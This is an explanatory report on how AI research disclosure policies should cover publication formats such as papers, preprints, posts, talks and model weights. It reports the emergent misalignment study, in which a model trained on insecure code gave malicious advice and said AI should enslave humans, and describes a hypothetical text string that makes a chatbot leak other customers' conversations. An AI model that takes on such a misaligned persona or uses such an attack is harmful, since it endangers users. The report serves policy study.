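# Which publication formats responsible disclosure policies for AI research should cover

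## What disclosure policies are and how AI research reaches the public

A disclosure policy is a set of rules about what researchers may make public, when, and after whose review. Most AI findings carry little risk, and publishing them lets other people check the work and build on it. A few could help someone cause harm. True information of this kind is usually called an information hazard, and some AI policies extend the term to findings that could speed up dangerous AI development.

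In this report, an output is anything through which a finding leaves the group that made it, such as a paper, a post, a talk, a code release, a message or a remark over lunch. A format is the kind of output. A disclosure policy's scope clause lists the outputs, people and information the policy covers. Its wording matters a good deal in AI because researchers release the same finding in several formats, and the formal paper is often among the last.

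### Two practices with one name

People in AI use the phrase "responsible disclosure" for two different practices.

Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in software tells the maker first and publishes later, usually on an agreed timetable, so the maker can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Suppose a researcher discovers that a string of text makes a company's chatbot print other customers' conversations. The researcher reports the string to the company, the company fixes the flaw, and the researcher then publishes the finding.

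In pre-publication review, a group checks its own work for possible harm before releasing it. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word), but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. There was no flaw to fix and no outside maker to warn. Besides publishing or withholding everything, reviewers can delay the work, release it in stages, share it only with trusted people, or publish only some components, according to Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and other groups.

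Rules written for coordinated disclosure fit some AI research badly, because they assume that there is somebody to notify and that the wait ends when a fix arrives. Partnership on AI points out that a new method for making realistic fake video leaves nobody to notify and no fix to wait for. The method exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so no company is responsible for fixing it. Researchers who work on detecting fakes might be the right people to tell, but anyone can claim to be one, and searching for them reveals that the method exists.

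The confusion goes back at least to GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". A blog post published a day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), argued mainly for release. Its title borrows the security term for a flaw that the maker has had no time to fix. The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity said at the time, "None of us have any consensus on what we're doing" (quoted in Crootof, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, 2019).

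Publication format matters for both disclosure timetables and reviews of research. A social media post can break an agreed timetable just as a paper can, and a review that covers only papers will miss what researchers say elsewhere.

### The formats compared

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to describe how AI research is usually published. Authors submit a short paper, typically about eight pages, to a conference such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning. Other researchers judge its scientific merit. The conference posts accepted papers on its website and may invite the authors to present a poster or give a talk. Authors often also upload the paper to a preprint server, which hosts papers without peer review, and conferences generally tolerate this. Researchers in the field also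 expect authors to put their code online, and in many cases the trained model too. A single project can therefore yield four or five outputs, not counting blog posts.

The table gives the usual case for each format. Individual outputs depart from it.

| Format | Reach | Permanence | Technical detail | Speed | Who stands between author and audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Specialists worldwide, and others if the press takes it up | Lasting record | High | Months | Editors or conference chairs, and reviewers |
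| Preprint | Much the same | Lasting; old versions usually stay online | High | Days | The server's staff, who screen lightly |
| Blog or forum post | Anyone online | Author can edit or delete it; copies survive | Anything from a summary to a full method | Hours | Nobody, or an employer's communications staff |
| Talk and its slides | The room, or anyone online if organisers post a recording | Depends on the recording | Medium, more in answers to questions | Immediate once the date comes | Organisers, who choose the speaker but seldom check the slides |
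| Code or model weights | Anyone able to run them | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy | Complete | Hours | Usually nobody |
| Social media post | Sometimes enormous | Author can delete it; screenshots survive | Low, often one figure and a link | Minutes | Nobody |
| Shared document | Invited readers, and anyone they forward it to | Author can close access but not retrieve copies | Often very high, failed attempts included | Minutes | Nobody |
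| Conversation | One person or a few | Memory, unless someone takes notes | As much as the listener asks for | Immediate | Nobody |

Peer-reviewed papers are the only format that outside reviewers regularly examine closely before the audience sees it. Those reviewers look mainly for scientific merit, and their review comes late. The timing matters because, as Crootof observes, researchers can always publish later but cannot take back what they have published. Checking the third or fourth output of a finding can still limit how much detail spreads, but by then it is too late to decide whether to release the finding at all.

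Code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) differ in kind from the other rows. A reader needs skill, money and time to build a working system from a paper's description, whereas someone who downloads the weights already has the system. Shevlane notes that scientists see sharing a model as simply the best way to describe it, which is why researchers have tended to release AI systems under the customs that govern scientific reports.

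### One finding, from conversation to journal

The history of emergent misalignment shows how far the paper can lag. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can lead it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

Researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered by accident that a model trained on insecure code could give harmful answers to harmless questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They were studying how accurately models can describe themselves. They trained one on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, then asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100. It answered 15, and it rated its own alignment, meaning how well it matched human values, at 40. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, mentioned this to his wife,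 Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. The researchers then tried harmless questions, and the model replied with advice to take expired medication and statements that AI should enslave humans.

The team posted a paper in February 2025. On 23 April, team member Evans gave a talk about the work, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and guessed that many listeners had already come across it on Twitter. He then presented results he called "unpublished and hot off the press". The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model than the one in the main experiments. It also appeared in base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, and in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A dataset of harmful medical advice could produce the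 effect as well as code could.

Other groups published related findings before the journal version appeared. Quanta Magazine reports that in June 2025 a team at Imperial College London published its own study of models trained on bad medical advice, and OpenAI published tests that traced the effect to a "misaligned persona" and found that further training could reverse it. The Truthful AI team's work appeared at ICML 2025, another large machine-learning conference. *Nature* published the extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026, eleven months after the first posting.

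This history is useful because it is ordinary, and nothing in it suggests that anyone should have withheld the finding. A rule triggered by journal publication would have applied only after a preprint, a conference paper, a talk, a magazine feature and two outside follow-ups. A rule triggered by the preprint would have covered the main result in time but missed the new material in the April talk. One case cannot establish how common this pattern is, but Shevlane's account of preprints being posted alongside conference submissions suggests that it is not unusual.

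### How the question arose

AI researchers had argued about openness before 2019, but GPT-2 gave them a specific case to debate. OpenAI staff first shared its outputs informally. A senior member of the company told Shevlane about generating fake news samples on a laptop in an airport and posting them to colleagues on Slack, where they alarmed people much more than samples from earlier versions had. In January 2019, researchers at Google, a rival, added pressure with a blog post that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system. OpenAI staff concluded that they should frame the subject before others did. Some of them also wanted a symbolic departure from the field's habit of releasing everything.

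On 14 February OpenAI published a blog post that linked to a technical paper and a code repository containing a small version of the model. OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In May it named its approach staged release, which meant releasing a family of models gradually, smallest first, and studying how people used each one between releases. By OpenAI's later count, the released versions had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model followed about nine months after the announcement.

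Reactions were immediately divided. According to Crootof, some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others proposed renaming it "ClosedAI". Several developers still copied the approach, including the Allen Institute for AI with its text generator Grover. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

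There is little evidence on whether the staged release prevented harm. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had publicly released a full-size model. When the staged release ended, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could build such models without its help. The lack of observed misuse could mean that the delay worked, but it is equally consistent with the model never having been very dangerous. The more lasting result was a precedent for treating formats differently, since OpenAI published the paper and the post immediately but held back the training data, the training code and the larger models' weights.

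In 2020, the NeurIPS conference instead attached its rules to the paper. It required authors to add a broader impact statement, a passage on how the work might benefit or harm society, and set up an ethics review for papers that ordinary reviewers flagged. One organiser told Shevlane that the ethics review was a response to 2019 papers that had drawn criticism on Twitter after publication, including one on generating a picture of a face from a voice recording. The statements averaged about seven sentences, and in roughly a tenth of papers, authors said that the requirement did not apply to their work. Thirteen papers went to ethics review, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. It accepted about 1,900 papers overall.

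Those numbers suggest the scheme was a weak filter, and by 2021 its organisers were saying that they wanted to educate authors more than to block papers. That year they replaced the separate statement with a checklist (the section on scope clauses covers conference rules). Shevlane argues that peer review was always a poor foundation for controlling risky technology, partly because rejection is too harsh a penalty to use often. His best example is the paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had delayed the preprint because it worried about speeding up AI progress, but NeurIPS gave the paper a Best Paper award. Also, if a preprint is already online, rejecting the paper withholds little more than the conference's endorsement.

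Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in May 2021, after two years of meetings with researchers. It makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including the likely consequences of their work and the computing power they used, and should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. Research leaders should review possible harms earlier and commend people who point them out. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors engage with consequences, and should run a separate review process for papers that pose serious risks. The organisation recognised that its advice carried a risk, because a frank account of possible misuse might show people how to do it. It suggested requiring the discussion for review and cutting parts of it before publication.

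The document's definition of publication covers more formats than its recommendations do. Partnership on AI counts preprints, blog posts and open-source code as "publication", along with peer-reviewed papers. But the first recommendation concerns what authors put in papers, whether or not those papers are peer reviewed, and the last two can work only at a conference or journal. Early review by research leaders is the measure most likely to cover a blog post, because it starts before anyone has chosen a format. The list of outputs omits talks, though the document mentions seminars as a place to discuss consequences.

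The emphasis was on formal venues because jobs, grants and tenure depend on them, so their rules carry weight that advice to bloggers would lack. But Partnership on AI itself describes a case that shows the limit of that leverage. In May 2020 a university press release announced that the publisher Springer would soon publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A large group of researchers protested in an open letter the next month. Springer replied that it had only been considering the paper and had rejected it, but the press release had already made the claim public.

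## Should the rules follow the format or the content?

A format-based rule applies to a kind of output, for example "all papers". A content-based rule applies to what an output reveals, whichever format the author picks. Someone drafting a disclosure policy can use either or mix them, and has roughly five options:

- have no review for harm
- review formal papers only
- control code, model weights and data, and leave words free
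- give the same content the same review in every format
- cover every format, but check the slighter ones less

The last option looks best, because the danger of a finding depends mostly on its content, while the format affects who hears about the finding and how much they can do with it. This judgement is based more on reasoning and a few case histories, several from biology, than on measurement.

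### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Reviewing research for harm makes sense only if publication sometimes helps people who would misuse a finding more than it helps people who would stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine which side gains more.

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Researchers often add that some other group will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this consideration because every group could use the same excuse. They suggest asking, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

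It also matters whether attackers see the research and can use it. Some never look at research, so the channel and the presentation affect whether they learn of a finding. Some outputs contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and further expertise. Attackers can also exploit defensive knowledge, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A strong scientific insight helps expert groups that could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps less capable groups, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

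The same questions apply to defenders, along with whether disclosure will bring more people to work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and found no simple remedy short of giving up master keys.

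Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research often resembles the locks, because the weakness often lies in people, as it does with fake video. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They consider only effects on security, so publishing a finding could make security worse and still be justified by its scientific or economic value. They base their conclusion on examples and argument, and did not try to count the cases.

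A group that learns to clone a stranger's voice from three seconds of recorded speech could release the finding as a paper with the full method, a blog post with sound clips, or a recorded talk followed by questions.

| | Paper | Post | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who notice | Those who follow research | Many more, including ordinary fraudsters | Few, unless a clip circulates |
| What they can do | Rebuild the system, if skilled | Little at once, but they know it is possible and can hire someone | Depends on the slides and the answers |
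| Defenders who notice | Speech researchers | Banks, telephone companies, the public | Specialists in the room |
| What they can do | Build and test detectors | Stop accepting a voice as proof of identity | Question the authors |
| Would attackers have found it anyway? | Depends on the finding | Same | Same |
| Does a good fix exist? | Depends on the finding | Same | Same |

The post reaches more fraudsters than the paper does, but also more banks, so it isn't simply a milder version. The level of detail can also vary within a format. If someone in the audience asks which training trick made the difference and the speaker answers, the speaker has revealed the hardest part of the paper. If the post links to working code, readers need hardly any skill to use the method. A reviewer can therefore judge little about an output's risk from knowing only that it is a blog post.

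### Content, timing, distribution and publicity

Researchers make several choices about a release besides its format. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) groups these choices under content, timing and distribution. Content is what researchers release: a system anyone can run, source code, training data, a trained model, a paper with more or less detail, or ideas for harmful uses. Timing is when they release it. They can do so immediately, on a fixed date, in stages, or after an outside event such as another group's replication, or they can reassess the decision every couple of months. Distribution is who gets access: everyone, people who ask and explain their purpose, people who have passed an audit, or an informal circle of trusted groups.

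In discussing distribution, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) note that public access comes with "varying degrees of publicity". They developed the point later that year in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), observing that researchers do not run a media campaign for every paper. Researchers already choose which results to promote and to whom, often for practical or commercial reasons.

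Publicity matters because drawing attention to an idea can itself cause harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three hazards. A product hazard is software that people with little skill can use for harm. A data hazard is detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that people with some skill can use for harm. An attention hazard arises when research directs people to a possibility they had not considered, such as cloned voices being useful for phishing. Keeping quiet reduces the attention hazard, but it can also delay defenses, because telephone companies may not make number spoofing harder until the public is worried.

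In a case from biology, scientists assembled horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from purchased DNA fragments. Specialists already knew this was feasible because others had assembled much larger genomes. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) argues that most people would never have connected those earlier projects with dangerous viruses, and that news articles about horsepox then spelled out the connection. Esvelt gives no example of anyone acting on the coverage, so the harm remains hypothetical. Still, a rule that covers "all papers" would have missed the news coverage, which Esvelt considers an efficient way of spreading the hazard. If a policy lets reviewers consider publicity, they can approve a paper and also ask its authors not to promote it.

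### No review for harm

Critics sometimes underestimate the case for having no review. Open publication lets other researchers find errors, lets defenders study an attack, and keeps a few wealthy laboratories from controlling the field. Several teams argued this way after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2. Grover's developers argued that attackers could easily build their own text generator and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

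Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments came from computer security, where they work because fixes are quick and easy. In AI, the usual substitute for a fix is detection, which is less dependable. The Grover team found that if someone ran its fake articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them.

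People who reject review also tend to disagree with its supporters about facts. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace the dispute to beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restricted release can reduce them, and how soon much more capable systems will arrive. Someone who thought in 2019 that such systems were decades away could reasonably see no need for review procedures, but that timeline is much harder to believe now.

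The objection about concentrated power deserves more weight. A laboratory that decides alone what is too dangerous to publish can keep its advances to itself and call this caution. But the objection applies to secrecy, and a review can end in publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that established procedures and institutions govern these decisions, so that "misuse" cannot become an excuse for secrecy. The problem would remain without review, because companies could still withhold results.

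### Formal papers only

The best argument for covering only papers is that acceptance by a journal gives them authority. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), written after two workshops held with Partnership on AI, points out that a rejected submission will probably get little attention. Acceptance brings press coverage and leads readers to assume that somebody has checked the work. Papers also tend to contain the method. They have named authors and a submission date, so there is an obvious point at which someone can refuse publication. A group produces few enough papers that reviewers can read each one properly.

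But a finding can become public before that moment. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal model. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a US government advisory board then recommended against publishing the manuscripts from Fouchier's laboratory and one other. Reviewing the paper could still protect the genetic details, but the conference audience already knew that the experiment had worked.

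The authority argument is also weaker than it looks, because readers who do not know what peer review is will not trust a finding less for lacking it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute itself says that work on preprint servers and in low-quality journals has received wide press coverage and affected how the public sees AI.

### Does reviewing papers push risky work elsewhere?

Some people go further and argue that reviewing only papers drives risky work into channels nobody reviews. The Montreal institute calls this a possible "black market" for research, in which authors whose work is rejected might publicise it some other way, where it would escape mainstream criticism and become more dangerous. Lewis and colleagues suggest that censorship in biology might similarly send worrying research "underground".

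The Montreal institute doubts its own scenario, in which stricter publication standards lead researchers to post rejected work online. Most AI researchers work at universities or companies and need respected publications to advance, so posting rejected work does little for them. The institute concludes that the danger is too small to justify keeping standards loose.

This reply depends on unreviewed outlets bringing little reward, which is less true in AI than in many fields. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-2 on its own website. A company researcher whose employer values a popular post loses little by skipping the conference. And even where career incentives discourage researchers from replacing a paper with a post, they don't discourage writing both, which is normal in AI.

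Neither the Montreal institute nor Lewis and colleagues report how many researchers switched publication channels to avoid a review, so displacement is a plausible conjecture. A test would compare submissions that a conference had flagged for ethics review with similar unflagged ones and check which findings later appeared elsewhere. Preprints posted before the review would not count as displacement, since the review could not have caused them. NeurIPS rejected too few papers on ethical grounds in 2020 to settle the question.

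The choice of which formats to cover does not depend on whether rules for some formats would push findings into others. Researchers already share findings in posts and talks, as with Evans's talk on emergent misalignment, without trying to avoid review. Displacement, if it happens, would widen an existing gap in coverage.

If a broader policy has reviewers check posts too, some authors may move to private chats. That could still be an improvement, because a chat usually reaches far fewer people than a post, but anything disclosed there would also be harder to notice.

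### Code, weights and data only

Restricting technical materials but not what researchers write or say is attractive because it targets what attackers can use directly. The boundary is fairly clear, and researchers remain free to describe, criticise and warn. OpenAI came close to this approach with GPT-2.

Ovadya and Whittlestone give two examples that offer some support for basing the rules on format. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video, had existed for three years when they wrote, but its creators had not shared their code and nobody had turned it into an easy product. By contrast, a technique for generating photographs of faces had been available for over a year, but only skilled people could use it until websites began producing fake faces for any visitor. Ease of use clearly matters in both cases. It is harder to say whether withholding the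 code kept Face2Face out of circulation, since companies may have had better uses for their engineers.

One objection is that words alone can be enough to create a risk. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Decades earlier, Japan had inferred from the public rejection of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols that Western powers thought such weapons useful. No technical data changed hands in either case. The problem can be more direct in AI. The string of text that makes a chatbot print other customers' conversations is the entire attack, and it fits in a social media post.

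Another difficulty is that withholding code stops only the less capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many groups could rebuild a model from a paper, while very few outside the research community could have had the original insight. Publishing the paper gives expert attackers that insight, which is the most valuable part of the work.

Withholding data can also hurt defenders. In 2013 two papers described a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, the papers left out the genetic sequence, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that too much caution can get in the way of assessing the risk. The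 case is the best evidence here against treating data as the safe thing to withhold, because other laboratories could read the alarming claims but at first lacked the material to check them.

### What researchers thought in 2019

In a survey taken seven months after the GPT-2 announcement, many researchers made a similar distinction between descriptions and materials. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

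Some of the survey's respondents were asked whether machine learning institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review, defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever work had some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be capable of changing what the group published. Respondents were told to take into account how much of researchers' time this would use. Of the roughly 370 who were asked, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed, while 19% somewhat disagreed and 14% strongly disagreed. The rest did not know. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted it to have higher priority.

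Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share seven kinds of material. Each person rated three, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that researchers should be encouraged to share, and a 4 meant that they needed a very strong reason not to.

| Material | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
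| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

The gap is wider at the top of the scale, where 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods and only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents in universities and in industry did not differ significantly.

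These answers show support for some kind of review, and they suggest that a policy restricting models would have met less resistance than one restricting descriptions. They do not show what researchers thought about format, because the sharing question grouped conferences, journals and the internet, and the review question left it unclear whether a blog post counted as publication. Respondents were also somewhat more academic and less cited than people who did not reply. The survey is best read as a record of opinion soon after GPT-2, years before AI chatbots had a mass audience.

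### The same review in every format

The simplest argument for a content-based rule is that readers can learn a dangerous method just as well from a post as from a journal, and nobody can make them forget it. A deeper argument is based on the number of people who can release a finding on their own.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with a hypothetical case in which vaccine researchers accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

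The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for such releases to happen too often, even when everyone means well. Each person estimates the value of releasing the finding, and each estimate contains some error. If any one of them can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. Let *V* be the true value, which is negative if release would do harm, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a person's error is at most *x*. The probability that one person wrongly judges a harmful release to be worthwhile is 1 − *F*(−*V*). If *N* people judge independently, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

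Suppose releasing the finding is harmful, with *V* at −1, and each person's estimate of *V* has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One person would then wrongly release the finding about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person releases it is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

The model says nothing about formats, but applying it to them is straightforward. A paper normally needs the consent of every co-author, while a post or a remark needs only one willing person. For a team of five, with a release worth either −1 or +1, the same assumptions give these figures:

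| Who must agree | Chance of releasing a harmful finding | Chance of releasing a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

Real colleagues share data and talk to each other, so their errors are not independent. The true differences will therefore be smaller, but they should still run in the same direction. A policy that covers only papers adds a check to the format that already requires the most agreement and leaves out the formats that any member can use alone.

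The bottom row describes a risk for people who design reviews. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something. If five reviewers each have a veto, they will stop a lot of good work.

The real examples that Bostrom and colleagues give are suggestive but not conclusive. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues say that it may be too soon to judge whether this was a mistake. The synthesis of horsepox may be another example. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether one scientist in a hundred went ahead with work that the others would have left alone.

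Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. People can pool their information and reasoning, although pooling may itself spread the danger when the information is hazardous. They can discount their own enthusiasm, because someone who is alone in wanting to act has probably misjudged. Or they can keep their opinion but leave the decision to a vote or an institution, as in pre-publication review.

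The main objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fairer vote might include outsiders affected by the decision. They also concede that the unilateralist's curse may do some good where people are already too deferential. Staff at AI laboratories may want to publish evidence that their employer's product is unsafe, and a rule that covers every format would also restrict any warning they could give the public.

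People can accept the argument from the curse without wanting the same review for every format. In 2019, respondents endorsed a discussion of at least an hour. Hardly anyone would hold one before each social media post, and staff who routinely ignore a rule for harmless posts may also ignore it when it matters. The section on deciding which outputs get reviewed discusses the burden of review.

### Every format, with lighter checks on slighter outputs

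Under the remaining option, content determines whether the policy applies, and the depth of checking varies. Committees that review research on human subjects already work somewhat like this. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, these committees exempt proposals with minimal risk, handle slightly riskier ones quickly, and reserve full review for the rest. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for possible abuse before sharing it, and that each review was "content specific". Neither example shows that such a scheme would work for AI posts and talks, and Ovadya and Whittlestone say they did not assess how well the practices they borrowed from other fields perform.

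The word "slighter" is risky because a short output is not necessarily a minor one, as the chatbot string shows. If reviewers give posts only a quick look because they are posts, they are again deciding by format, and the most harmful post will get no more scrutiny than a trivial one.

The level of review should depend on what an output adds to what reviewers have already cleared. A post that summarises an approved paper needs only a brief check, mostly for publicity concerns and for any detail the reviewers had asked to have removed. A post or talk that presents a new result should get the same review as a paper on that result. Format still affects the risk because it changes the audience, but reviewers should not rely on it instead of reading the content.

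Some decisions about disclosure can also be made before anyone has chosen a format. Esvelt proposes that experts confidentially review plans for the riskiest experiments in biology. In the horsepox case, reviewers might have suggested assembling a similarly large virus without such a deadly relative, or publishing the vaccine results without mentioning where the virus came from. An AI group that discusses a project's risks at the start will have less to decide when someone wants to post about it. Esvelt suggested trying these reviews in a few fields, and did not report a trial.

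Lighter checks can miss risks that build up across several releases, and better wording will not fix this. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two harmless pieces of research combine into something dangerous, and a "slow drip problem", in which work becomes dangerous so gradually that there is no clear place to draw a line. Five short posts could each reveal a little and together give away the method that reviewers removed from the paper. To catch this, whoever does the quick check needs a record of what the group has already released, including talks.

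## Writing the clause that says what a policy covers

An organisation can enforce a disclosure policy only on the formats it controls. A conference can reject a paper but cannot take down the authors' blog post about it. An AI laboratory can discipline an employee for publishing such a post but has no power over an outsider who makes the same discovery. Anyone drafting a scope clause should therefore start by asking what the organisation can do to people who ignore the policy.

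| Rule-maker | What it can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Conference or journal | The submitted paper, and the standing of people who want to publish there | People who never submit, and copies already online |
| Preprint server | Files that authors ask it to host | The same file on another site |
| Employer or university | Almost any format its staff use, through contracts and discipline | Outside co-authors who have agreed to nothing |
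| Funder | Outputs of the projects it pays for, through grant terms | Work that someone else pays for |
| Vendor (the maker of a flawed system) | People who accept the terms of its product or reporting scheme | Researchers who found the flaw without accepting any terms |
| State | People and companies under its jurisdiction | Most people abroad, and speech its constitution protects |

Employers' policies can cover the most formats, because a contract can apply to a spoken remark as easily as to a paper. Conferences partly rely on employers. NeurIPS (2026) reminds contributors in its current handbook that funders and research institutions may impose their own codes and reviews. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy leaves authors to obtain any clearances they need. An author with an accepted paper may still lack an employer's permission to publish it.

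### Conference rules and the outputs that come first

Besides those two, large conferences that publish AI security work include ICML and USENIX Security. The four conferences' current rules differ in what authors must tell the maker of a flawed system, but all of them let authors publish elsewhere while the paper is under review.

| Conference | Telling the maker of a flawed system | Outputs allowed during review |
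|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners" | Preprints, including versions on personal sites and social media |
| ICML 2026 | No rule of its own | Preprints and talks, if authors do not advertise the work as an ICML submission |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Required "no later than the rebuttal deadline", the last date for answering reviewers; exceptions are rare | Preprints and talks, without wide advertising |
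| USENIX Security 2027 | No set deadline; reviewers judge the ethics of each paper | Preprints, talks, and disclosure of flaws "to vendors or the public" |

The limits on advertising are meant to protect anonymous reviewing by keeping reviewers from learning whose paper they are reading, not to prevent harm.

Suppose a researcher posts the string of text that makes a chatbot print other customers' conversations, and a month later submits a paper about it to NeurIPS. The post breaks no preprint rule, but it may well conflict with the sentence on disclosure if the chatbot's maker asks people to stay silent until a fix is ready. NeurIPS describes its code of ethics as guidance on "research submitted to NeurIPS", so the code doesn't apply to the researcher until the paper is submitted. The organisers could then count the earlier post as a violation. NeurIPS lists penalties that include revoking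 a paper's publication and informing the authors' institutions, and reserves the right to investigate even after the conference. But the string has already been public for a month by the time the code applies, and a researcher who never submits doesn't risk these penalties.

The sentence also relies on the system's owner to supply a disclosure procedure. If the owner has none, authors have nothing to follow. If a finding doesn't concern a particular owner's system, as with a new method for faking video, only the code's general request to discuss consequences applies. The NeurIPS code is much broader in prohibiting "circulation" of research that facilitates illegal activity, which read literally would include a forum post. But NeurIPS has no means of stopping circulation outside its own conference.

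ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code and refers readers to it for a fuller discussion. It tells authors to identify risks directly associated with their work, but doesn't require them to fully cover speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Its example of a privacy and security problem concerns personal data in a paper, so it offers authors little guidance on newly discovered attacks.

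The security conferences are more specific. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy counts weaknesses of any kind in deployed systems as vulnerabilities, which would include the chatbot string. Authors could meet its disclosure deadline by telling the company just before the rebuttal deadline, even if they had posted a preprint in the first week of review. Reviewers might still reject the paper, because the conference expects researchers to avoid "gratuitous harm" to users. A drafter can prevent this by requiring authors to notify the company before the first public output, whatever its format. ACM CCS, another security conference, asks authors who analyse real-world vulnerabilities to explain how they limited harm, for example through responsible disclosure. ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* requires that discussion in any paper with potential ethical concerns, but the requirement covers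 only papers.

Some conferences push authors to release more. USENIX makes acceptance conditional on publishing the code, data and models behind a paper, except any that authors cannot share for reasons such as licensing or the risk of misuse. ICML now publishes the original submission of every accepted paper, including supplementary material, alongside the final version. If a reviewer persuades the authors to cut a dangerous detail, readers could still find it in the original unless the organisers make an exception. A laboratory that reviews papers only after acceptance is therefore too late, so its scope clause should treat submission as a disclosure.

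Conferences also look for harm selectively. NeurIPS (2026) still reserves its ethics review mainly for papers flagged in the main review. Ethics reviewers can only comment, and the chairs reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

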